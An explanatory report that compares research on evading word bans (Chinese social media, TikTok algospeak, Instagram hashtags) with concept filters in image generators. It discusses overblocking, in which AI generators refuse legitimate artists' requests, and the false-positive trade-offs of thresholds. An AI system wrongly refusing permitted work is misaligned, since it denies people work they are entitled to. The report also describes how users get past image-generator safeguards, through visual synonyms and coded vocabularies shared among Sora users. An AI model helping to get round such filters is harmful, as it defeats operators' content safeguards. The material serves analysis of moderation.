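# What censorship evasion research predicts about concept filtering in image generators

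## What is a concept filter, and why compare it with censorship?

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Such programs reached the general public in 2022, and OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools alone produce 4 billion images a week. Companies that run image generators commonly exclude nudity, gore and convincing pictures of real people. A concept filter is any mechanism meant to stop an image generator from producing a given kind of content, however a user requests it.

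The last clause of that definition is the hard part. Websites have banned words for decades, and for just as long users have replaced them with coded words that the intended reader understands but the filter misses. Researchers have measured this kind of evasion on social media, especially in China, for more than ten years. Filters on image generators are much newer, but people trying to get past them start from a similar position, because software screens their text before they can get what they want.

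### One request, from prompt to picture

Suppose someone asks an image generator for an oil painting of a battlefield at dusk. This is a useful example because the person doesn't want gore, but the subject is closely associated with it.

Software may first check the prompt against a blocklist, a list of forbidden words or phrases. It matches only letters, so if "battlefield" is on the list, the request fails even if the prompt also says "oil painting". OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the image generator's safeguards, mentions blocklists in various categories. OpenAI compiled them from its work on the previous model, its own search for risks and early users' results. It presumably added some entries only after someone had used the phrase to get an image it wanted to block.

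A classifier, which processes the whole sentence, is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into classes, here allowed and forbidden. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for testing the safety of image generators, notes that the usual classifiers depend on a large, fixed training set and perform poorly on risky content unlike anything in it. Newer systems use a large language model that applies a policy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks each request before it goes to the image generator. A second model, which handles both text and images, then checks all the inputs, including any photograph the user has uploaded for editing. A language model can probably recognize that a painted battlefield is ordinary art, but it cannot determine what the requested painting will look like because the image has not been generated yet.

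Many systems also change the prompt before generating an image. With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrote the user's prompt to remove the names of public figures, describe branded objects generically and add detail. The thinking mode described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) can search the web and develop a basic prompt into a detailed image. So the generator may receive a paragraph about smoke, mud and broken lances that the user never wrote. Rewriting can remove a forbidden element, but OpenAI found that early versions of the DALL·E 3 rewriter also sometimes added people to a scene.

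The image model, which then generates the picture, can also be part of the filter if its developer has trained it to avoid certain content or kept that content out of the training data. OpenAI removed the most explicit images from DALL·E 3's training data, but it loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent imagery that it had used for DALL·E 2. Those filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which biased the resulting model against generating them. A social network has no comparable stage, because deleting a word from posts doesn't remove it from users' memories.

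The last step is the picture check, a classifier that examines the generated image before the user sees it. It can catch the battlefield image if it shows mangled bodies, but it may miss small details. OpenAI tested successive versions of its DALL·E 3 picture classifier on 64 offensive images, many of which were harmless except for one small region. The first version caught one and the last caught 50.

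The user now gets either a picture or a refusal, and the refusal can come from several places. Google Cloud's developer documentation distinguishes between a model that declines to draw, a filter that blocks the prompt and a filter that blocks the finished image. According to the documentation, Google checks both the prompt and the image for sexual, violent and hateful content and for celebrities. It checks only the prompt for vulgar language and personal information such as card numbers. If a customer has not allowed people in pictures, it also checks for faces, but only in the image. This division makes sense because vulgar language is in the text, while a face can appear in the image even if the prompt didn't ask for one.

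A layered filter combines prompt checks, picture checks and a model trained not to produce the content. OpenAI tested its 2026 version end to end with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures, and the main model delivered a forbidden picture for 1.09% of them. The prompts were deliberately hard, so this figure doesn't show how often the filter fails in ordinary use. The test set was also fixed, so it measures how well the filter handles attempts OpenAI already knew about, while the history of word bans is largely about the attempts people devise later.

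### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

A concept filter usually converts a sentence into an embedding before classifying it. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, so that items with similar meaning lie close together. Google's *Embeddings*, a lesson in its machine-learning course, illustrates this by giving each dish one number for how much it resembles a sandwich and another for how much it resembles a dessert. Apple strudel might be at (0.5, 0.3) and a hot dog at (0.2, −0.5), with shawarma close to the hot dog and far from the strudel. Real word embeddings often have 256, 512 or 1,024 numbers, few of which represent anything a person could name. A model can learn them from context by giving similar embeddings to words that appear in similar sentences.

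This is why embeddings look promising against coded words. A substitute may share no letters with the banned word, but if people use the two in the same kinds of sentence, a model trained on those sentences should place them near each other. This report uses "meaning-level detection" for filtering based on the meaning a trained classifier or language model assigns to a text, instead of on the words in it. Older embeddings, as the Google lesson mentions, gave each word a single position for all its senses, which works poorly for an everyday word that has picked up a second, private meaning.

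The DALL·E 3 picture classifier used CLIP, an existing model, to convert each image into an embedding. A small model then turned the embedding into a safety score.

To turn scores into decisions, the operator chooses a threshold, and the classifier blocks anything that scores above it. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. At any threshold, the classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an innocent item that it blocks, and a false negative is a forbidden item that it lets through.

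To illustrate the effect of moving the threshold, suppose an image generator receives 10,000 requests, 100 for forbidden content and 9,900 for permitted content.

| Threshold | Forbidden requests blocked | Forbidden requests missed (false negatives) | Innocent requests blocked (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 500 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 blocks 20 more forbidden requests, but also 450 more innocent ones. Wrong refusals rise from 50 of 120 to 500 of 590. Innocent requests so outnumber forbidden ones that a small error rate among them can produce more wrong refusals than correct ones. At 4 billion images a week, wrongly refusing one innocent request in a thousand would mean roughly four million wrong refusals.

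Overblocking means refusing legitimate requests because they resemble forbidden ones, and the people it affects are often artists. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists who work with these tools, describes one who asked DALL·E 3 for a Gustave Moreau painting of Oedipus and the Sphinx. The system refused twice, and she sent the same words a third time. The sphinx in Moreau's own painting of the subject is bare-breasted, so a check for nudity may have caused the refusals. Artists in the study supposed that a rejected image had contained nudity and that another attempt might not.

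Google lets customers of its Gemini text models set the threshold to block few, some or most risky responses, as Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains. Its Imagen image generator had a similar setting. Google warned developers using Firebase, its app development platform, that one of the looser Imagen settings would block fewer requests but might increase objectionable content. Outsiders seldom see the scores, and Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* states that the company withholds them for some of its sensitive internal filters. Independent researchers studying a commercial generator therefore mostly have to send it prompts and count what comes back.

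### The word and the thing

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, an operator needs a better classifier, and OpenAI's attempt to build one for DALL·E 3 exposed a problem with any prompt filter. The operator wants to ban a kind of picture, but the filter checks only a description, which may not match the picture as closely as one might expect.

To detect what it called racy images, those with nudity or sexual content, OpenAI needed many labelled pictures. As a shortcut, it ran the prompts through a text-moderation tool and gave each picture the label of its prompt. The labels were noisy, because flagged prompts could still produce harmless pictures. OpenAI then relabelled the set with a Microsoft tool that scores the image itself, and people checked 1,024 pictures by hand to find a sensible cut-off for the score.

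On one test set, the classifier's false positive rate fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, while the share of racy pictures it caught barely changed, from 87.6% to 87.4%. On another, the share it caught rose from 83.0% to 89.8%. The classifier improved because its labels now depended on the pictures, which made them cleaner.

Harmless prompts can produce unwanted images too. Early versions of DALL·E 3 occasionally generated suggestive images, especially of women, from harmless prompts, including a description of someone enjoying a picnic. They also generated public figures whom the prompt hadn't named. Banning names from prompts cannot prevent that, and OpenAI's response included a classifier that checks the finished image for public figures.

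Those mismatches were accidental, but a user can also produce one on purpose with a visual synonym, an innocent description of something that looks like the forbidden thing. The prompt doesn't have to contain a forbidden word or, read literally, have a forbidden meaning. OpenAI's testers found that the early system was vulnerable to visual synonyms, and the company concluded that prompt classifiers were a weak point and that it needed several layers of protection.

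How well a prompt's words predict the picture seems to depend on the concept. In the 2026 test of OpenAI's full system, 77.0% of the prompts written to produce forbidden pictures produced harmless ones without being blocked. The share was 90.4% for political content but only 10.4% for sexual content, where the system blocked nearly all the rest. Part of this may be due to the image model's training or to changes to the prompt, and the published figures do not separate the causes. Still, counting suspicious prompts would give a poor estimate of the number of forbidden pictures, and a much worse one for political content than for sexual content.

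### What the older research could predict

Three bodies of research are relevant to how people will respond to these filters. The oldest studies state censorship of Chinese social media, where platforms must suppress topics the government forbids and do so partly with lists of banned words. Researchers have collected posts, checked later which had vanished, and traced the substitutes that users adopted for censored names and events. Both sides have a great deal at stake and keep adapting, so this research is the natural place to look for evidence of how quickly coded words appear and how much work it takes to keep up with them.

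Commercial platforms are the second case. Some restrict hashtags, and users suspect some of showing videos to fewer people when the captions contain certain words. The penalty is mild, usually a smaller audience, and people sometimes try to evade a ban that no company has announced. This is closer to the situation of image generator users, who risk a refusal or, at worst, losing their account.

In the third body of work, computer scientists build programs to detect coded language and test them on expressions new to the programs. This work is most directly relevant to the language models that now process prompts.

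Some users of AI generators already try to evade filters the way people evade censorship. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), a study of OpenAI's video generator Sora, found users who treated its restrictions as puzzles. They believed the moderation worked by keywords, shared advice on getting around it, and together developed an alternative vocabulary that changed as the filter did. The evidence is the users' own remarks, so it shows that people do this, but not how often it works.

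The comparison with censorship is about how filters work. A government that deletes criticism of itself and a company that blocks gore in its image generator may both use a word list, but using the same tool doesn't make them morally alike.

Like a censor, a prompt filter must infer meaning from text whose author can always rephrase it. But the shared tool doesn't guarantee the same results. A coded word on a social network has to make sense to other people, whereas a prompt only has to work on a model. An image generator's operator can also inspect the finished picture, a later check that a censor who bans words doesn't have. The question is which findings about people evading word bans should carry over to image generators.

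## How do people get round word bans?

A word ban applies to an expression, but the people it affects usually care about the meaning, which they can convey in other ways. They respell the word, swap in a similar-sounding one, invent a nickname, switch to another script, put the text into a picture, or leave the word out and rely on context. Researchers have documented all of these methods, mainly on Chinese social media and TikTok. It helps to sort them by what the writer changes, because that largely determines what kind of filter could catch the result.

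### Six kinds of change

The smallest change people make is to the spelling. TikTok creators promoting a business, for example, have written "blink in lio" for "link in bio". Readers can work this out after a moment, but a filter that matches only the original phrase won't catch it.

A writer can also replace a banned word with one that sounds like it. This is easy in Chinese, where many characters share a pronunciation. The best-known example comes from the 2000s, when the Chinese government promoted a "harmonious society" and people said sarcastically that censors had "harmonised" a deleted post. They then began writing "river crab", which sounds almost the same as "harmonious" in Mandarin.

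People in democracies do this too. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (Weener and Chang, 2026) describes how Taiwanese protesters in 2024 adopted the name "Qing Niao", or Bluebird, which resembles "Qing Dao", the name of the protest site, in both sound and writing. The Taiwanese state wasn't censoring them, but they wanted to get round moderation on Threads, a social network whose owner, Meta, had announced a few months earlier that it would show users less political content.

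People can give a new meaning to an existing word, which needn't look or sound like the one it replaces. During the pandemic, Chinese users called health workers in white coveralls "Big White". In 2025, American TikTok users called protests "music festivals", The Daily Dot reported. Satire goes further, because a writer can praise something in ordinary words and trust readers to notice that the praise is absurd.

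People who know more than one language or script often switch between them to get round word bans. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) reproduces a caption from a Chinese video about *The Hobbit* in which the creator replaced half of the word for "elf" with the letter L. Zhao guesses that the creator was worried about a rule against superstition.

People can also move the message to another medium, such as by posting a picture of a statement instead of typing it. In early 2025 TikTok users who wanted to talk about resisting the US government made videos about "cute winter boots". According to The Mary Sue, some chatted about boots while a sign or tablet in the shot showed the real message.

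Other boot videos relied on context to convey their message. The post looked innocent, but it linked to a shop page where the item for sale might be Elie Wiesel's *Night*, a book about the Holocaust. In User Mag's *TikTok's 'cute winter boots' trend explained*, the owner of one account said the phrase was chosen because the algorithm favors products. User Mag also found that some creators used so many coded references that their videos were incomprehensible. The main drawback of evading filters on social media is that the audience may miss the message too.

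### What users recommend and what they write

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, surveyed users of Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and listed fourteen strategies for avoiding censorship. Three change the spelling or look of characters, one uses sound, two use meaning, and four switch language or script (counting emoji as a script). Three more turn text into a picture, sometimes disguising the picture too, and the last hides the real message in a harmless post's comments or edit history.

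The researchers drew up this list from their own years on Weibo, so it shows which methods experienced users know about, not how often people use them. Respondents thought the most effective methods were satire, acronyms (the initials of a phrase as spelled in Latin letters) and homophones (words that sound alike). These three have little in common, which suggests that users had not found one reliable weakness in the censorship. However, the researchers did not test these opinions against Weibo's filters. Most of the 526 valid responses came from young women, and about two-thirds came from students.

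A Chinese survey platform took the survey down after two days for politically sensitive content, and Weibo suspended the accounts of two researchers who had shared it.

In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied abuse in a very different setting, discussions of otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. They extracted 4,013 distinct abusive terms from Weibo posts and found that 39.9% involved slang, abbreviation or some kind of substitution. Insider slang and memes made up 26.5% of all the terms, letter abbreviations 6.6%, sound-alikes and look-alikes 5.0%, and emoji 1.8%.

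On the English-language site Reddit, the total was 22.8%, and sound-alikes and look-alikes were rare, at 0.3%. The writing system probably explains part of that gap. On both sites, though, about two-thirds of the altered terms depended on insiders knowing what they meant. Much of this slang may have nothing to do with moderation, since groups also use private language to show who belongs. But the count also misses the most successful disguises, because it starts from posts that a classifier had already recognised as abusive.

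### Leaving the label off

Some people evade word bans without using coded words. In 2012 Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr began to restrict content promoting eating disorders, largely through hashtags, the searchable labels users attach to posts. Instagram blocked results for some hashtags, and all three platforms showed warnings when people searched for certain terms.

In *Beyond the hashtag*, Gerrard (2018) looked for this content through user profiles and the platforms' own suggestions rather than hashtags. Of 2,612 posts, only 779 had any hashtag. The share was 35% on Instagram (561 of 1,612) and 22% on Tumblr (218 of 1,000). Users recognised one another by signals in their profiles and the style of their pictures. Many also wrote that they were not promoting anything, which Gerrard interprets partly as a message to moderators.

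The platforms' recommendation systems also helped people get round the bans. Once Gerrard had shown an interest in the subject through research accounts, the systems began to suggest more of it, and Pinterest emailed suggestions almost daily. A hashtag ban therefore did little to keep the material from people who were already looking at it.

A filter based on labels would have had nothing to match in 70% of the posts Gerrard studied. We can't tell from these figures how many people dropped hashtags because of the restrictions, since Gerrard has no count from before 2012 and many ordinary posts have no hashtags anyway.

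### Altered words in 200,000 film summaries

The largest count of coded words in this literature comes from film-recap videos, which retell a film's plot over clips and print the narration as captions. Zhao collected 200,913 of them from 96 Chinese-language YouTube channels. The genre is useful for studying coded words because films often depict crime and violence, and because creators often alter the caption but leave the spoken word intact, which makes the original easy to recover.

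Zhao used software to extract the captions from the video frames, then used GPT-4o, a language model, to find words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters and to infer the originals. Zhao checked every entry by hand, and the final dictionary contained 2,067 altered terms.

About 80% of the channels altered words at least sometimes, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. The table shows how often the channels altered dictionary words in eight of the fifteen topics.

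| Topic | Altered | Left plain | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.51% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.25% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 167,343 | 3.47% |
| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.23% |
| Police | 8,391 | 255,548 | 3.18% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 58,269 | 2.65% |
| Superlatives and rankings | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.79% |
| Medicine | 1,046 | 87,713 | 1.18% |

Across all fifteen topics, creators altered about 90,000 of 3.3 million occurrences, or 2.7%, so even words that somebody thought dangerous usually appeared in plain form. These words included "first" and "most". Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and creators seem to have applied this rule to film plots too.

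These figures are a lower bound because Zhao counted only replacements with Latin letters, which are relatively easy to identify, and excluded euphemisms, emoji and words that creators had split up or skipped. The dictionary also leaves out some very short abbreviations because their meaning was too uncertain. It contains hardly any politically forbidden names, and Zhao suspects that creators avoid those subjects completely. If so, the strictest bans would produce the fewest coded words.

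Zhao found that creators altered a smaller share of words in the 498 videos where they had worked a paid advertisement into the narration. Zhao had expected creators with money at stake to be more cautious. After allowing for caption length, audience size and differences between channels, the share was 1.26 percentage points lower than in other videos, and 3.11 points lower for the 189 most frequently altered terms.

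The change varied by topic. The share for police words fell from 3.33% in videos without advertisements to 1.33% in videos with advertisements that the same channels posted on the same day, while the share for superlatives rose from 2.21% to 3.02%. Zhao's explanation is that creators with a sponsor took more care over explicit rules. This fits superlatives better than medical words, whose share barely changed (0.91% to 0.96%) even though Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, warns about those too. Zhao can't explain why creators relaxed about the other topics, and 498 videos from 26 channels are a small sample for comparing fifteen topics.

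### Filters that people imagine

Most of these channels also had accounts on Douyin, usually with far more followers, so Zhao thinks they were writing mainly for Douyin. Yet Douyin says many of the words they altered are allowed. One of its vice-presidents said the restrictions apply to people selling goods, and that coded terms such as "rice" for money are "just rumors being spread around".

A company has reasons to play down its filtering, and outsiders can't easily check. But creators' choices also differed from the advice of the commercial tools they use to look for risky language before posting. Zhao restored the original words in a sample of captions and ran them through two of these tools. The tools flagged 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, and raised about 4,000 flags on words that creators had left alone. Creators, toolmakers and Douyin evidently each had a different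 idea of what was forbidden.

This behaviour is usually called algospeak. Users adopt coded words because they believe a platform's algorithm penalises the plain ones. Zhao's study builds on interviews from the summer of 2022, in which 19 TikTok creators in the United States, Britain and Canada explained where such beliefs come from. Many had learned by posting a video and seeing whether it disappeared. Others copied fellow creators or studied the published rules.

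Most of the creators interviewed had concluded that TikTok searches written text for keywords, so they changed their captions more than their speech, although some also whispered risky words. Their main complaint was that the software ignored context. One creator who made educational videos about sexual assault said that TikTok had removed one as bullying because it contained the word "harassment". The interviewers had recruited people by searching for coded words, so everyone they spoke to already used algospeak. The creators also could not confirm why a particular video had been removed.

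Personal experience seems to explain only part of what people believe about censorship. For *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024) surveyed 627 British users. Of these, 12.8% said TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14.1% said it had suppressed something. Nonbinary respondents were more likely than men to think TikTok censors posts about social justice, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they posted such material or reported having it removed. Only 24 respondents were nonbinary, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Still, Ungless and colleagues found no clear link between having been censored and believing a topic is censored, and they suggest that some beliefs come from other people's reports.

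A YouTube spokesperson told the BBC that the site has no list of banned words, but people still avoid words they think are banned, so such denials appear to have little effect. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) adds that this avoidance ends up shaping the algorithm whether or not the belief behind it is correct.

A substitute's popularity is therefore good evidence that people fear using the original word, but weak evidence that a filter blocks it, and even weaker evidence that the substitute works. The Sora users who thought moderation worked by keywords were in a similar position to these creators, because they could see a refusal but not its cause. If image generator users behave similarly, some of their coded words will be meant to evade filters that don't exist.

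### What a detector would need

A blocklist is enough for any coded word that moderators already know and that has no common innocent use. When the TikTok interviewers searched for 70 known coded terms, three returned no videos, only a reminder of the rules or a helpline number, so TikTok evidently knew those three. Once a coded word is well known, posts that use it are easy to find. Weener and Chang collected 62,321 posts about the Taiwanese protests by searching for "Bluebird" alone, and in a random sample of 100, 97 were about Taiwan or social mobilisation.

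Catching new respellings and sound-alikes requires a rule, because nobody has listed them yet. Software can strip out stray symbols, treat look-alike characters as the same, or compare words by pronunciation. Switching to Latin initials is harder to undo. One abbreviation in Zhao's data could mean either "kill a person" or "dead person", and only the rest of the caption could show which was meant. Software must first read text inside a picture, as Zhao's did with the captions, but that text is then no harder to filter than typed text.

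Detecting nicknames and euphemisms requires knowing what people mean by them. Rules about letters and sounds can't identify "music festival" as code for a protest, and a list that included the phrase would also catch posts about real festivals. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) identifies 13 types of such language in 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai. The terms were stable and well known to their audience, but looked innocent.

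An experiment by Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, supports placing meaning above spelling in this order. They took 20 false statements about Covid-19, disguised up to five words in each in seven different ways, and asked language models whether the disguised statements were misinformation. GPT-4o-mini still caught more than 80% of the statements when five words were respelled, but an average of 2.7 code words per statement was enough to make GPT-4o-mini miss half.

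Code words were about as hard to decode as paraphrases. When a sentence contained a single code word, GPT-4o-mini recovered the original in only 40% of cases. It is a small model from 2024, and current models would probably do better. People who use real code words also teach each other what they mean, which gives readers and models a chance to learn them.

Understanding the words perfectly may not be enough to detect satire, missing labels or messages placed elsewhere, because that also requires knowledge of context. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes newer videos that signal their subject through images and sounds with a private meaning, which a text filter does not process. Gerrard found a similar problem with text. Some of the shorthand in the profiles also appeared on ordinary fitness and nutrition accounts with the same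 meaning, though lower target weights sometimes distinguished the profiles from those accounts.

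## How fast do coded words appear and change?

A filter can deal with a coded word once somebody has noticed it and worked out what it means. How much that helps depends on whether people are still using the word by then. That depends on turnover, the rate at which users invent coded words, moderators catch them and users move on to new ones. Discussions of turnover often mix up four different lengths of time.

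| Length of time | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first substitute | the platform bans a word | somebody uses a substitute |
| Time to spread | somebody first uses the substitute | most people who want a substitute know it |
| Time to detection | somebody first uses the substitute | moderators ban it |
| Time in use | somebody first uses the substitute | people stop using it |

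How fast a banned word gets its first substitute can be very different from how fast people replace that substitute. Somebody might think of a substitute within a minute of a ban, and people might then use it for ten years because no moderator bothers to block it.

Most of the precise timings in this research are for deleting posts, which is different from banning words. A moderator can remove a post ten minutes after it goes up without adding its coded word to the blocklist, so the next person can still use the word.

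### Substitutes that come before the ban

When users can see the filter working, the first substitute can appear almost immediately. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) reproduces exchanges from the gaming platform's chat in which the filter replaced part of an insult with hash marks and the player sent a shortened version a message or two later. The other player had just seen the hash marks, so the two didn't need to have agreed on a code. However, all the code words of this kind that the researchers observed were insults, which are unusually easy to guess.

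Chen, Zhang and Wilson (2013), in *Tweeting Under Pressure*, studied timing on a much larger scale. They followed 280,250 Weibo users for 44 days in spring 2013 and collected 36.5 million posts and the comments on them. They used software that groups texts by shared words to pick out 37 trending topics, each about a real event such as the Boston Marathon bombing. Two native Chinese speakers then looked for morphs, coded words that replace a censored name or term. A morph counted as new only if it had appeared no more than 100 times in the data before the topic began.

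Eleven of the 37 topics had new morphs. Weibo most heavily censored the topics about an official mocked for his expensive watch after an earthquake (81.6% of posts removed) and a taxi driver who claimed to have met President Xi Jinping (36.2%). In these topics, morphs appeared in 63% to 97% of posts and comments, depending on the type of user. They were rare in moderately censored topics.

In both heavily censored topics, people used morphs from the start, before any sign of censorship. In the taxi story, the morph and the driver's name were about equally common at first. Ten hours after Weibo censored posts containing the name, use of the morph rose sharply and use of the name fell. Because the morph already existed, those ten hours measure how long it took to spread. Chen, Zhang and Wilson note that this is a single example and that something other than censorship may have caused the increase.

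The morph in that story was "Beijing taxi driver". Anyone retelling the story might use that phrase without thinking about censors, especially if they had forgotten the man's name. In another topic, a young woman who had died at a shopping mall became the "girl from Anhui". Some of what looks like foresight may therefore be ordinary description. This also helps explain why a ban on a name can fail immediately, since people already have other ways to refer to the person.

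The remaining topics don't follow a single pattern. Weibo censored posts about the woman's death on the first day, when people mostly used the plain names. The morphs appeared over the next four days, after the censorship had stopped. A topic about bird flu lost 20% of its posts but had no morphs. In two topics that Weibo didn't censor, morphs outnumbered the original words on at least one day, apparently because people found them funny.

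### How a substitute catches on

Only about 9% of the people in these discussions used both the original word and a morph, so few switched partway through. Morphs became more popular because people who joined later used them from the start.

Comments probably helped readers learn what the morphs meant. In the heavily censored topics, 44% of comments used a morph even when the post above them used the plain word, compared with 10% in topics with little censorship. A reader who had never seen the morph could work out its meaning from the post.

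However, Weibo doesn't seem to have censored comments for their content. Chen, Zhang and Wilson saw comments disappear only if they were spam, contained malicious links or belonged to a deleted post. The commenters were probably trying to avoid a filter that didn't exist, much like the film-recap creators who altered words that Douyin says it allows. Most of the evidence for the popularity of morphs comes from comments, so it shows which morphs people adopted in a censored discussion, but not which ones got past the censor.

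A coded word also has to be easy to understand to spread. In the experiment by Fillies and colleagues, heavier disguise also made the altered terms harder for the language models to interpret. The models stood in for human readers, and people who share a private vocabulary may understand such terms better. Still, if strangers can learn a coded word quickly, moderators probably can too.

### How quickly moderators respond

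Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013), in *The Velocity of Censorship*, measured how quickly Weibo removed posts. From 20 July to 8 September 2012, they checked about 3,500 accounts once a minute, choosing users who often had posts deleted. Weibo returned a particular error message for some of the posts it had removed, which let the researchers distinguish these from posts that users had deleted themselves.

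Weibo removed 4.5% of the 2.38 million posts in the sample. Removals were most common between five and ten minutes after posting. Nearly 30% of them came within half an hour and about 90% within a day, but some came a month or more later.

Most people's posts probably stayed up longer before being censored than those in the sample. Within the sample, users who lost more posts also tended to lose them faster, which suggests that Weibo may have watched some accounts closely. In a one-week check the following year, Chen, Zhang and Wilson found that about half of the removals from celebrities' accounts came within an hour, compared with less than a fifth for ordinary commenters.

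Weibo took longer to react to a new subject than to an individual post. For 24 topics, Zhu and colleagues estimated the time from the first post in their data to the start of heavy deletion. The shortest was 47 minutes, for a sex scandal, and the longest was 22 days, for a story about "corpse plants" in the city of Dalian. The median was about nine hours. Weibo generally reacted fastest to subjects that were also popular with the wider public.

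The study's best example of a coded word is a sarcastic name for China that swaps one character for a look-alike. For more than three weeks, the researchers saw at most six deleted posts containing it per day. Then, on 22 August, Weibo removed 14 within several minutes, including some that were several weeks old. The researchers think a censor had discovered the word and ordered a purge. If so, detection took at least 25 days, even though Weibo was deleting many posts by the same users within minutes.

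Zhu and colleagues suggest that Weibo bans coded words when they become popular, so two friends can use a new one without attracting much attention. Weibo can also lift bans. It was blocking searches for a reversed spelling of "Communist Party" on 4 April 2011, but allowed them again by 20 October.

How soon users look for a substitute also depends on what the platform tells them. Weibo openly refused some posts and held others for review, in one case for more than five hours. It showed some posts only to the users who wrote them, who could not tell that anything was wrong. A Roblox player can see the hash marks and try again immediately, but a Weibo user whose post is hidden from others may not look for a new word for days.

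### Instagram hashtags, 2011 to 2014

The Weibo data covers only a few weeks, so the best evidence on whether coded words keep changing year after year comes from Instagram's restrictions on eating-disorder hashtags, which probably began in April 2012. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) identified 17 hashtags that Instagram had moderated, then found 672 variants by searching for similar spellings and checking them by hand. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) analyzed the same data further in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*. The data covers 2.4 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014.

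Both studies measure how much a variant differs from the original word by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For example, changing "library" to "lybrary" takes one substitution, a distance of 1, while changing it to "lybrarie" takes two substitutions and an insertion, a distance of 3.

Chancellor and colleagues found that edit distance grew over time. Stewart and colleagues also found that variants in general became more frequent, particularly those at distances of 3 and 4. Edit distance can exaggerate how much a word has changed, so these results may overstate how far people moved from the banned spellings. For example, "libraryyyy" is at distance 3 from "library", but readers would still recognize it and a simple rule for removing repeated letters would correct it. The most common variants at distances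 of 3 and 4 were versions of one group's name with digits attached, so a single popular name may account for much of the growth.

After Instagram restricted the hashtags, their use fell by an average of 52%. Instagram had blocked searches for the banned tags but still let people post with them, so rejected posts can't explain the fall. People may have dropped the tags because they no longer helped anyone find their pictures.

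The variants didn't fully replace the originals, and on average they had 70% fewer posts. But a few grew far larger than the tags they came from, and Stewart and colleagues found that 51% of the 2.4 million posts had at least one variant and none of the originals. The average can still be this low because it gives a hashtag with a hundred posts as much weight as one with a hundred thousand.

Some of these variants may not be disguises. Variants at a distance of 1 appeared in 41.1% of posts, and the most common include "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders", which are the ordinary adjective and plural. A block on the exact original would miss these words too, but people may well have used them without trying to evade it.

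Posts with variants also received 15 to 30% more engagement, such as likes and comments. Stewart and colleagues accounted for differences in members' popularity, in case popular members happened to prefer variants, and still found more likes on posts with variants further from the original. But the people who looked up the stranger spellings may have been more committed to the subject and more likely to respond to anything they found there.

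New members drove much of the change. Other things being equal, the odds that a post contained a variant rose by about 32% with each calendar year, but fell by about 21% with each year since the member's first post in the data. Newcomers brought in the unusual spellings and later gave many of them up. Stewart and colleagues treat the spellings partly as a sign of belonging. Newcomers may also have a more practical reason to use them, since they need strangers to find their posts through hashtags until they have followers.

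None of this proves that the restrictions caused the changes. Instagram didn't choose at random which hashtags to moderate, and tags can go out of fashion on their own. The researchers collected the posts in late 2014, so anything that users or Instagram had deleted before then is missing. If older posts were more likely to have been deleted, growth would look faster than it was. The researchers also searched for variants by spelling, so they would have missed substitutes that looked nothing like the original tags.

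### Words that last for years

"Unalive", meaning dead or to kill, is the best-known coded word in English and has hardly changed. It was already common in April 2022, when Language Log's *Algospeak* quoted a *Washington Post* article about it. More than four years later, Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill “unalive”*, describes it as routine online and reports hearing people use it aloud. Scientific American also notes that it has spread to some offline spaces.

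Like "Beijing taxi driver", "unalive" already existed when TikTok users needed it. In *from cool to selfie to slay*, an interview with the Illinois public radio station WILL, the linguist Adam Aleksic traces the word to a 2013 Spider-Man meme, which somebody remixed as a Roblox meme in 2018. People discussing mental health on TikTok then began using it seriously.

TikTok could block "unalive" with a single blocklist entry, and it almost certainly knows the word, since newspapers have explained it to their readers. Aleksic thinks people use it because TikTok suppresses videos containing "kill". Dash is less sure that platforms always punish the plain word, and suggests that nobody may be willing to find out. Either way, the platforms seem to tolerate the substitute. When the TikTok interviewers searched for other coded terms, nearly all still returned videos, so the platforms may tolerate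 many of those too, although TikTok could have been showing the videos to fewer people.

Once a word is this familiar, people may also use it for reasons unrelated to a filter. Dash mentions that gentler words give some people a little distance from upsetting subjects. So a coded word's long use, like its popularity, is weak evidence that it still gets past a filter.

Recent research has found other coded words that last. For example, *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* describes stable terms on Douyin and Kwai that appeared in at least 11.05% of the potentially harmful videos in the sample.

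*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) found 184 different coded expressions in Chinese online reviews, of which 111 appeared only once and a few appeared repeatedly. An expression that occurs once in a sample may be common elsewhere, so these figures don't show how long each one lasted. They are consistent with a pattern in which people make up many coded expressions on the spot and keep very few of them.

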